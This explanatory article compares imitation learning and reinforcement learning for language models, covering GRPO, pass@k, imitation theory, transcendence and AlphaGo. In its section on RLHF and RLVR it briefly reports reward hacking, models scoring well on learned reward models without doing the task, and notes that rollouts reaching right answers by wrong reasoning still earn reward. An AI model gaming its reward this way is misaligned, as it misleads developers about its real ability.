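# When reinforcement learning adds capability beyond imitating a strong demonstrator

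## Imitation, reinforcement learning and what "beyond the demonstrator" means

In imitation learning, a machine learns to copy a demonstrator, which may be a person or another machine. In reinforcement learning (RL), the machine makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use both, usually starting with imitation. A common view, which the AI researcher Jason Wei gives in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, is that imitation brings a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and after that "beating the teacher requires walking your own path".

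A lab that limits reinforcement learning for safety reasons gives up whatever capability the method adds beyond imitation, so safety policy depends on how much that is. Labs already face this choice. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, a lab may find substitutes, but if it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, the lab gives up more by abstaining.

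### Copying a demonstrator

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe this in reinforcement learning terms in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action.

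The example used from here on is an arithmetic problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? The written solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each.

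Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation learning on a fixed set of example answers like this one. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the model gives the example answers a higher probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

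Training maximises this quantity over all the examples. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.5 after "4 × 2 =", that token contributes log 0.5, or about −0.69. An update that raises the probability to 0.9 raises the contribution to about −0.11. Pretraining, the earlier and far larger stage, has the same objective, and its demonstrator is everyone who wrote the text. When another model wrote the example answers, training on them is usually called distillation.

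Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's and the model's probability distributions, a measure of how far one is from the other. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out this equivalence and identifies SFT with behaviour cloning, an older name for plain imitation. The divergence reaches zero only when the model reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities exactly, including the probabilities of mistakes. If a tutor forgets to turn dozens into cookies one time in ten, a model trained on enough of the tutor's data will forget just as often, because nothing in the objective depends on 6 being the right answer.

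*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its human examples and keeps it from finding better ways to reason that people don't use.

### Learning from scored attempts

Outcome-based reinforcement learning requires a problem and a way to score the result, but no worked solution. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model, and a verifier is anything that scores it, such as a unit test, an answer key, or a second model trained to judge. For the problem about Beth's cookies, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare the last number in the rollout with 6.

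Many recent systems use a procedure called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. On the cookie problem it runs like this:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts, say eight. Two end in 6. The other six go wrong somewhere: one shares 8 cookies among 16 people, another divides 96 by 4.
2. The verifier gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the rest 0.
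3. A program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43. The result is the rollout's advantage: +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one.
4. An update to the parameters raises the probability of the tokens in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.
5. A penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

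Then the cycle begins again with fresh rollouts from the updated model. In symbols, leaving out the averaging over tokens, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\bigr)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here G is the group size, A_i is the advantage of rollout i, and ρ_i is that rollout's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip removes the incentive to push ρ_i far from 1 in a single update. β sets the strength of the drift penalty.

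The reward applies to the whole rollout. If one of the eight rollouts had reached 6 by adding the 4 and the 2 in the question, it would have received the same +1.73 as a sound solution.

Training recipes vary a lot in how tightly the penalty holds a model near its starting point, and some have no penalty. Shao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.04 and drew 64 rollouts per question. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 and drew 16 rollouts per question. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the point the model was held near moved during training.

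Sampling is a more basic limit. If all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves the cookie problem on 2% of attempts has about a 28% chance of producing even one success in a group of 16. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the effect of this limit on small models trained from scratch on puzzle games. In the games a key usually opens a chest, but after a few failures the player does better to switch to a hammer. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did learn it at the 1-in-232 level. In one run, the probability of switching on one obstacle rose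 by 93 percentage points although the model had never tried the switch there during training. So the method has to sample successes, but not on every problem it ends up solving.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model fitted to human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers. They then had labellers rank the model's outputs, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and trained GPT-3 to score well on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tulu 3*, the score comes from a program that checks correctness, as in the cookie example. DeepSeek-AI kept to rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because, at large scale,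 they had seen models find ways to score well with learned reward models without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking.

SFT and reinforcement learning are similar enough that Shao and colleagues write both as one formula, in which each update makes some text more likely in proportion to a weight. In SFT, people supply the text and every example has weight 1. In GRPO, the model supplies the text and the weight depends on the reward, so it can be negative, which makes the text less likely. In best-of-n distillation and expert iteration, which fall between the two, a model imitates only the best of its own attempts.

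### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that reinforcement learning takes a model "beyond" imitation may mean that the trained model beats its own starting point, or that it beats the demonstrator's average attempt. Or they may mean that it solves problems that the demonstrator, or the base model (the model before the training step in question), would not solve in any realistic number of attempts. These claims need different evidence, but people often cite a result that establishes one as support for another.

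Testing whether reinforcement learning improves a model over its starting point requires only a before-and-after comparison on problems outside the training set, and there is plenty of evidence that it does. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without SFT, and its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By itself, this gain doesn't show whether imitation could have produced it too, since SFT also improves a model over its starting point.

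Such gains can also have mundane causes. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they had started from, all of which write long chains of reasoning before answering. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out of tokens, about 82% of the change in score came from how often a model finished its answer within the limit. A model that can solve the cookie problem but takes too long can therefore score much higher under a tight limit by learning to finish sooner. This is a real improvement and saves money on tokens, but it is far from producing new mathematics.

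To show that a model beats the demonstrator's average, the demonstrator must be scored on the same tasks. This is easy in distillation, because the teacher is a model that can be run on those tasks, but harder when the demonstrations are human text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero passed the average score of human AIME participants, which DeepSeek-AI used as a baseline, but those participants are at best a rough proxy for the millions of people who wrote the pretraining data.

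A model can beat its demonstrators without any reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models purely to predict the moves in human games. They proved that, in their idealised setting, a model that exactly copies the mixture of its experts can never do better on average than the best of them. But lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest moves, which works like a majority vote in which the experts' scattered blunders cancel out. At low temperature, models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less diversity in its data. The same effect applies to the forgetful tutor, who converts dozens correctly nine times in ten. A copy that always picks the tutor's most likely conversion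 will get that step right every time. So when a trained model outscores its demonstrator's average, it should be compared with a plain imitator sampled at low temperature.

The claim about new problems is the strongest, and "new" can mean new to the student's own base model or new to its teacher. A student that copies a stronger model may learn to solve problems far beyond its base model's ability without solving any that its teacher could not.

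### Counting attempts with pass@k

The standard measure for the claim about new problems is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves a harder version of the cookie problem on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. With 256 attempts, it is over 99%.

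In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k of the n samples and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of possible k-attempt trials that would have failed. With 4 successes in 200 samples and k = 64, the estimated chance of at least one success is 79%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the simpler formula would give 73%. The simpler formula is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

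The gap between one attempt and many can be wide. Chen and colleagues found that their code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100. This leaves plenty of room for training to raise pass@1, the single-attempt accuracy, without adding a single problem to those the model could already solve. Imagine a base model that has a 2% success rate on each of 100 problems, and two ways in which reinforcement learning might change it:

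| Hypothetical model | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: 2% on every problem | 2% | 73% | 99% |
| After training, version A: 60% on every problem | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| After training, version B: always solves 60 problems, never the other 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both trained versions are thirty times better on the first try. Neither solves a problem that the base model would be likely to miss in 256 tries, and version B has lost the ability to solve 40 problems. With a new capability, by contrast, the trained model might succeed once in ten attempts and the base model once in a million, which gives the base model only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a thousand tries.

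A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once in a large, stated number of attempts. According to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), it is "under active debate" whether reinforcement learning expands this boundary, as in the one-in-a-million case, or mostly makes the model more reliable on problems already inside it. Imitation can also cause the kind of loss seen in version B. When Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning a model on the same GSM8K solutions, its accuracy with one guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved in 100 guesses fell sharply because repetition had made the model overconfident and its guesses too similar.

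Pass@k is an imperfect test of the boundary. When a problem has a numerical answer, a large k gives the model many chances to guess it, and a rollout that reaches the right number through wrong reasoning counts as a success. For this reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read through the working on some of the hardest problems. Code that has to pass a set of unit tests is much harder to get right by accident. The paper also points out that with an astronomically large k even random typing would produce a correct solution, so "can solve" means little without a stated number of attempts. Its main comparisons used up to 1,024.

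Sampling settings also affect the comparison. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison at one temperature can favour whichever model it suits. Token limits can make a base model look incapable when it only reached the limit before finishing. Yang deals with this by treating a problem as unsolved only if the model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. With only eight attempts, however, a model with a 2% success rate would still fail every one about 85% of the time.

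Pass@k cannot compare a model with human demonstrators, because nobody can draw a thousand independent attempts from a mathematician or a Go champion. The evidence that the model solves problems these people could not has to be something else, such as a move that strong players had overlooked for centuries or a problem that experts had tried for years without solving.

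## What theory says imitation can and cannot reach

Whether copying alone could have produced a given ability is partly a mathematical question. Theorists studied it for robots and game players long before language models, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions about the learner and its demonstrators. Several of the results are more favorable to imitation than its reputation suggests.

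### Errors that build up over a long task

An imitator learns what to do in the situations its demonstrator encountered. A mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. For example, someone who has only watched good drivers hasn't seen how to recover when a car drifts partly off the road.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Take a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and an imitator that disagrees with its demonstrator on a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits. If J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, and π* is the demonstrator's policy, then

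$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of T because every step is a chance to make the first mistake, and another because that mistake can spoil all the steps after it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100, which guarantees nothing because the total cost of 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway.

Actual losses depend on how much a mistake affects later steps. If the first mistake ruins every later step, an imitator that errs independently on 1% of steps loses about 37 of the 100 on average. If each mistake affects only its own step, the imitator loses one on average. But Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the extra loss grows with the square of T, so nobody can remove the square without further assumptions.

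Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself. For every state it reaches, the demonstrator supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
3. The new states and answers join the old ones, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats.

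The learner now gets lessons on the grass verge as well as on the road. The guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon+O(1)$$

where ε is now the error rate on states that the learner's own policies reached, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When the demonstrator can put things right within a few steps, u is around 1, and the bound for a 1% error rate and 100 steps falls from 100 to 1, plus the constant. When a wrong action is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

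DAgger uses no reward, so compounding error is an argument for training on the learner's own attempts. Reinforcement learning does this, but imitation can too if the demonstrator is available to label those attempts. A human expert may not have the patience, but another model can do the labeling. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text and a teacher model scores each token. Both bounds take the demonstrator's performance as the baseline, so they limit how far an imitator falls short but give no reason to expect it to do better than the demonstrator.

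Plain imitation can sometimes avoid the penalty without any questions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the log-probability objective that language models use. They first assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the demonstrator's. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

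$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is expected total reward instead of cost, π̂ is the imitator's policy, and R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. The bound does not depend on T, the number of steps in the task. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, then R is 1 and J is the success rate. With a million candidate policies and 14,000 demonstrations, the imitator's success rate is then within one percentage point of the demonstrator's, with 95% confidence.

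This does not contradict the older bound. A policy that errs on 1% of its steps can still do badly over 100 steps. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a whole attempt. Until the first departure, both are in the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. Later mistakes cannot add to it. More demonstrations reduce it at a rate that does not depend on the length of the task, as long as the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, the set of candidate policies grows with the length of the task, and so does the number of demonstrations needed.

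Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. On a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between imitator and expert stayed roughly constant or shrank as the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. On a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, the gap grew. They attribute this to the policy, because longer bracket strings need a more complex network, which takes more data to learn. A long task can therefore be hard to imitate even if errors do not compound.

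The guarantee relies heavily on the assumption that the demonstrator is consistent. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the bound on the gap between learner and demonstrator shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. Foster and colleagues prove that letting the learner query the demonstrator during training doesn't improve this rate in general. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, which is often false when a small model copies a large one.

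*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies that case. Suppose a tutor solves the problem about Beth's cookies sometimes by multiplying 4 × 2 first and sometimes by multiplying 2 × 12 first, choosing the order by some elaborate habit. Both orders lead to 96 cookies. A student who copies the tutor exactly has to learn the habit, but one who knows that both orders are equally good can ignore it and needs to represent only the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect if the student takes that action and the tutor finishes the job. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns this way by asking the expert about states the learner reaches. They also proved that these questions are necessary, because in some two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, any method that relies on recorded demonstrations needs a number of them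 proportional to the number of states.

The experiments compared OVI with plain imitation and DAgger on four simulated control tasks, using an expert network 64 neurons wide and learners between 2 and 64 wide. Plain imitation and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still did well with the smallest network. In a separate constructed problem, OVI matched the expert's reward although its behaviour never came to resemble the expert's. These are small tasks, and the number of questions in OVI's guarantee grows with the fifth power of the task's length, so the result establishes a principle but does not yet provide a practical method for language models. Still, it suggests that a small student should gain from practice on its own attempts even when a recorded demonstration exists for every task.

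### Averaging away the demonstrators' mistakes

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues beat their demonstrators only at low sampling temperature. A faithful copy's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most probable moves, so the model no longer matches the average and can outperform the best expert.

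Suppose many tutors each answer a question correctly 40% of the time, and their wrong answers are split evenly among six numbers. A model that copies them gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 10%. It scores 40% if it samples from those probabilities and 100% if it always picks the most likely answer. But if the tutors share a misconception and all their wrong answers are the same number, that number has a probability of 60%, and always picking the most likely answer scores 0%. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model pick its most likely answer more often, so it reduces scattered errors but makes a shared error like this one more frequent.

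In the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to see where the gain came from. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. This pattern is consistent with the gain coming mostly from avoiding occasional blunders.

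Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the human moves were in common positions to see why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 had failed to surpass them. Variety fell as the rating limit rose. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but random errors don't account for the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players in the stronger group mostly lack the same skills, so a vote among them cannot supply those skills.

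Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the condition in a setting where they controlled every error. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew only part of it and held false beliefs about the rest, and trained a language model on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, with independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert.

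Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors are seldom independent, but they describe two other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators that don't require independent errors. The first relies on people writing more about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model that copies the typical answer to a legal question is mostly copying lawyers, and it can outscore every individual on a test covering many subjects. The second relies on combining knowledge. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the country, although neither expert could.

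Imitation can therefore reach some answers that no single demonstrator had, but it is unclear how far this goes. Zhang and colleagues say that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise. Combining two known facts is also only a modest kind of novelty.

A verifier can catch an error that all the demonstrators share, which a majority vote cannot. If every tutor believed that a dozen is ten, they would tell Beth that each person eats 80 / 16 = 5 cookies, and a model that copied them would give the same answer at any temperature. An answer key that lists 6 would mark this wrong however many tutors agreed on it. Reinforcement learning could then correct the misconception if the model multiplied by 12 at least occasionally.

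### Rare successes and coverage

That proviso can take many attempts to meet. If a model solves a problem on 1 in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts contains a success, and the model learns nothing from the other 624. Success rates can easily be this low. A four-step solution has a success rate of 1 in 10,000 if the model gets each step right one time in ten. With eight such steps, the rate falls to 1 in 100 million, whereas a single demonstration shows the learner all eight.

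Smarter exploration can help in some environments, but a learner that has only a set of candidate policies and the means to try them is limited. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formal version of the theorists' saying that "policy learning methods cannot explore". Li constructs environments whose states are easy to cover by a standard measure, but in which the number of samples any such learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Methods that also learn the value of actions can avoid this. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about which attempts are worth making, but that knowledge comes mainly from imitation.

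*The Coverage Principle* (2025) examines what pretraining has to achieve for this to work. Its central quantity is coverage, roughly whether a model gives good answers enough probability for them to turn up in a reasonable number of samples. Coverage predicted success in repeated sampling better than the KL divergence did, which is the quantity that pretraining minimises. The difference is easiest to see with two hypothetical models, on problems that each have exactly one correct solution:

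| Hypothetical model | Average log-probability of the solution | Problems solved within 256 attempts | Groups of 16 that contain a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 1% on every problem | −4.6 | 92% | 15% on every problem |
| Uneven: certain on half, 1 in 10,000 on the rest | −4.6 | 51% | 100% on the easy half, 0.16% on the hard half |

The two models do equally well on the training objective, but they are very different starting points for reinforcement learning. The even model produces both successes and failures on every problem, so it can learn from all of them. The uneven model has nothing left to learn on the easy half, where every rollout succeeds, and almost nothing to learn from on the hard half. A lab therefore cannot tell from the training loss alone how much reinforcement learning will add.

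Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed with puzzle games that coverage need not extend to every problem separately. How far real base models' coverage extends, and whether training extends it, are empirical questions.

### How much one attempt can teach

A common argument for imitation is that a demonstration contains far more information than a reward. Information theory makes this precise. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, one pass/fail reward carries on average

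$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. That is at most one bit, and much less when the result is nearly certain in advance.

A demonstration carries as many bits as the model finds it surprising. Take a correct solution of 50 tokens, to each of which the model gave a probability of one half, so that it carries 50 bits. Not all of these concern how to solve the problem. If the model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of writing any correct solution at all, log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The remaining 36.7 bits pick out this correct solution from all the others, and they cover matters such as wording and the order of the steps. Here is how the useful part compares with a reward:

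| Model's success rate | Average bits in one pass/fail reward | Bits in one demonstration that bear on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 13.3 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

When the model rarely succeeds, one demonstration is worth about 9,000 rewards. That advantage is gone once the model succeeds half the time, and part of imitation training still goes to learning the details of the demonstration's wording. This gives labs a reason other than habit to start with imitation and move to reinforcement learning as the model improves.

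The comparison leaves out how hard each kind of data is to get. A lab can generate millions of rollouts and pay only for computation, whereas a correct demonstration of a hard task may take an expert days or may not exist. The comparison also ignores the source of the information. A reward from a unit test can give the model information that no demonstrator had, while a demonstration contains only what the demonstrator knew. Finally, counting bits does not measure how well training uses them. Because the reward applies to the whole rollout, a failure makes the sound steps less likely along with the faulty one.

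*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves a related result about learning from only the end of a text. In its main example, a generator writes a string of zeros and ones, and the probability of each new digit depends on the last d digits through a simple formula with unknown weights. A learner has to predict the final digit after d² steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that sees whole strings needs at most about d/ε examples to reach error ε, while one that sees only the final digits needs about d²/ε. With d = 100, that is roughly a hundred times as many. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of a decoding problem, learning from final digits alone can also be computationally infeasible even when learning from whole strings is feasible.

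The result of Doron-Arad and colleagues supports the intuition that intermediate steps are worth having, but it concerns a learner that receives someone else's final answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the intermediate steps itself and can see all of them, but it lacks a judgement on each one. The result therefore applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

### When checking is easier than doing

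The reward so far has come from an outside source, such as an answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a model trained on a fixed set of human judgements, which makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning helps at all. The data are pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer that people preferred. A lab can train the policy directly on those pairs, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Or it can fit a reward model to the pairs and do reinforcement learning on its scores. The reward model cannot contain any information about people's preferences that is absent from the pairs, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues point out that using a reward model can therefore lose information but cannot add any.

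They prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end at the same policy. The conditions are perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly what the policy can, so that every possible reward r(x, y) is the log-probability that some policy π gives to answer y. The reinforcement learning here includes a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, and its best possible policy has a known form:

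$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

If r is the logarithm of π(y | x), the numerator is π(y | x) and the denominator is 1, so the reinforcement learning step returns π, the policy that defines the reward.

Suppose an article has only two possible summaries, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. In the usual model of preferences, a reward model fitted to these preferences scores A higher than B by log 4, about 1.39. Reinforcement learning on those scores makes A four times as likely as B, or 80% to 20%. Training directly on the pairs, with no reference model to stay close to, gives the same split.

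In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models of several sizes to summarise text, and used DPO for both routes so that only the training pairs differed. On the direct (offline) route, the pairs came from human preference data. On the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The reward model was trained on the same human data, starting from the same model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was consistently higher, by around 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data.

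The researchers then went through the explanations that they and others had proposed:

| Proposed explanation | What Swamy and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | The labels on them come from a reward model that learned from the old data, so they add no information |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy near its starting point | Both routes used the same regulariser, and the gap remained |
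| More samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | Online training still helped when all the pairs came from a single model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which needs an explanation of its own |

None of these tests rules out a partial contribution. Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks a rule for recognising a good answer is much simpler than a rule for producing one. In their example of a maze, a learner can recognise a correct route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, and a handful of examples can teach that rule. To produce a route from anywhere in the maze, the learner needs to know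 the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to need less data to find simple rules, so a reward model can learn to recognise good answers from far too few examples to teach a policy directly. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to search for a policy that does well by the simple rule. This search leaves out the many policies that fit the human data but do not do well by any simple rule.

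A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This is indirect evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Stronger evidence comes from two tests in which Swamy and colleagues removed this gap in difficulty. In one, they cut the summaries to two words, which made writing about as simple as judging. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1% at most. In the other, they replaced human taste with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a particular reference summary. A model has to know the reference text to judge by that standard, and if it knows the text, it can write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although a further round of offline training raised the score a little, so the models had not yet reached the maximum.

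These are good tests because the hypothesis could easily have failed them. But they cover only one task, with modest models and a learned reward, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis also implies that the benefit should disappear with unlimited data, since enough examples would teach the policy the right choice everywhere. In their experiments, the gap stayed roughly the same as they added data, which they take as a sign that summarisation needs far more data than they had.

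The puzzle mostly goes away when the verifier is an answer key or a unit test. Neither is learned from the demonstrations, so checking the model's own attempts against them adds new information to training. The gap between checking and doing still matters because it makes such verifiers practical to build. A programmer can often write a test for a piece of software in much less time than the software itself.

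### When theory predicts a gain from reinforcement learning

The model must already succeed now and then, within the number of attempts the lab can afford. Once it does, theory gives reasons to expect reinforcement learning to beat plain imitation under any of these conditions:

- The demonstrators share a mistake, or all lack the same skill, and the verifier's verdict does not depend on what they believe.
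- Checking an answer is much simpler than producing one, and there are too few demonstrations to teach the policy directly.
- The learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, and no demonstrator is available to correct the learner's own attempts.

Reinforcement learning can add much less when a large model has plenty of consistent demonstrations of exactly the tasks it will face. When mistakes are scattered, a lower sampling temperature may deliver the same improvement without further training. When successes are extremely rare, demonstrations should come first. If a few of them raise a model's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the share of 16-rollout groups that contain a success rises from 0.16% to 15%, giving reinforcement learning enough successes to learn from.

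Board games meet these conditions unusually well. The rules determine who has won, regardless of what experts think of the moves, and recognising checkmate is far easier than achieving it. Successes are also plentiful, because a program playing against an equal copy of itself wins as often as it loses.

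## Game-playing systems trained both ways

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained neural networks to play Go and the video game StarCraft II. They used both imitation of human players and self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Self-play produced a much stronger player in both games, but reinforcement learning's share of the improvement is harder to determine because search and human data also contributed a lot. Researchers later found a case in Diplomacy where self-play was not enough and a case in chess where it was not needed.

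### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained the program AlphaGo in three stages:

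1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions. It picked the human's move in 57% of new positions. This stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.
2. A copy of that network improved by reinforcement learning over 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. This took one day on 50 processors.
3. A value network learned to estimate from a position who would win. Its training positions came from 30 million further games of self-play, one from each game.

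The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. Without searching ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

Even after self-play, the network was probably weaker than the people it had first copied. The human-trained network, used on its own, had an Elo rating of 1,517. A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79% of games, so winning 80% against that network implies a rating of roughly 1,760. Two programs ranked 6 dan on the server that supplied the human games were rated about 1,900, and the people in the data ranked from 6 to 9 dan. The human-trained network was evidently much weaker than the players it copied, and a day of self-play closed only part of the gap.

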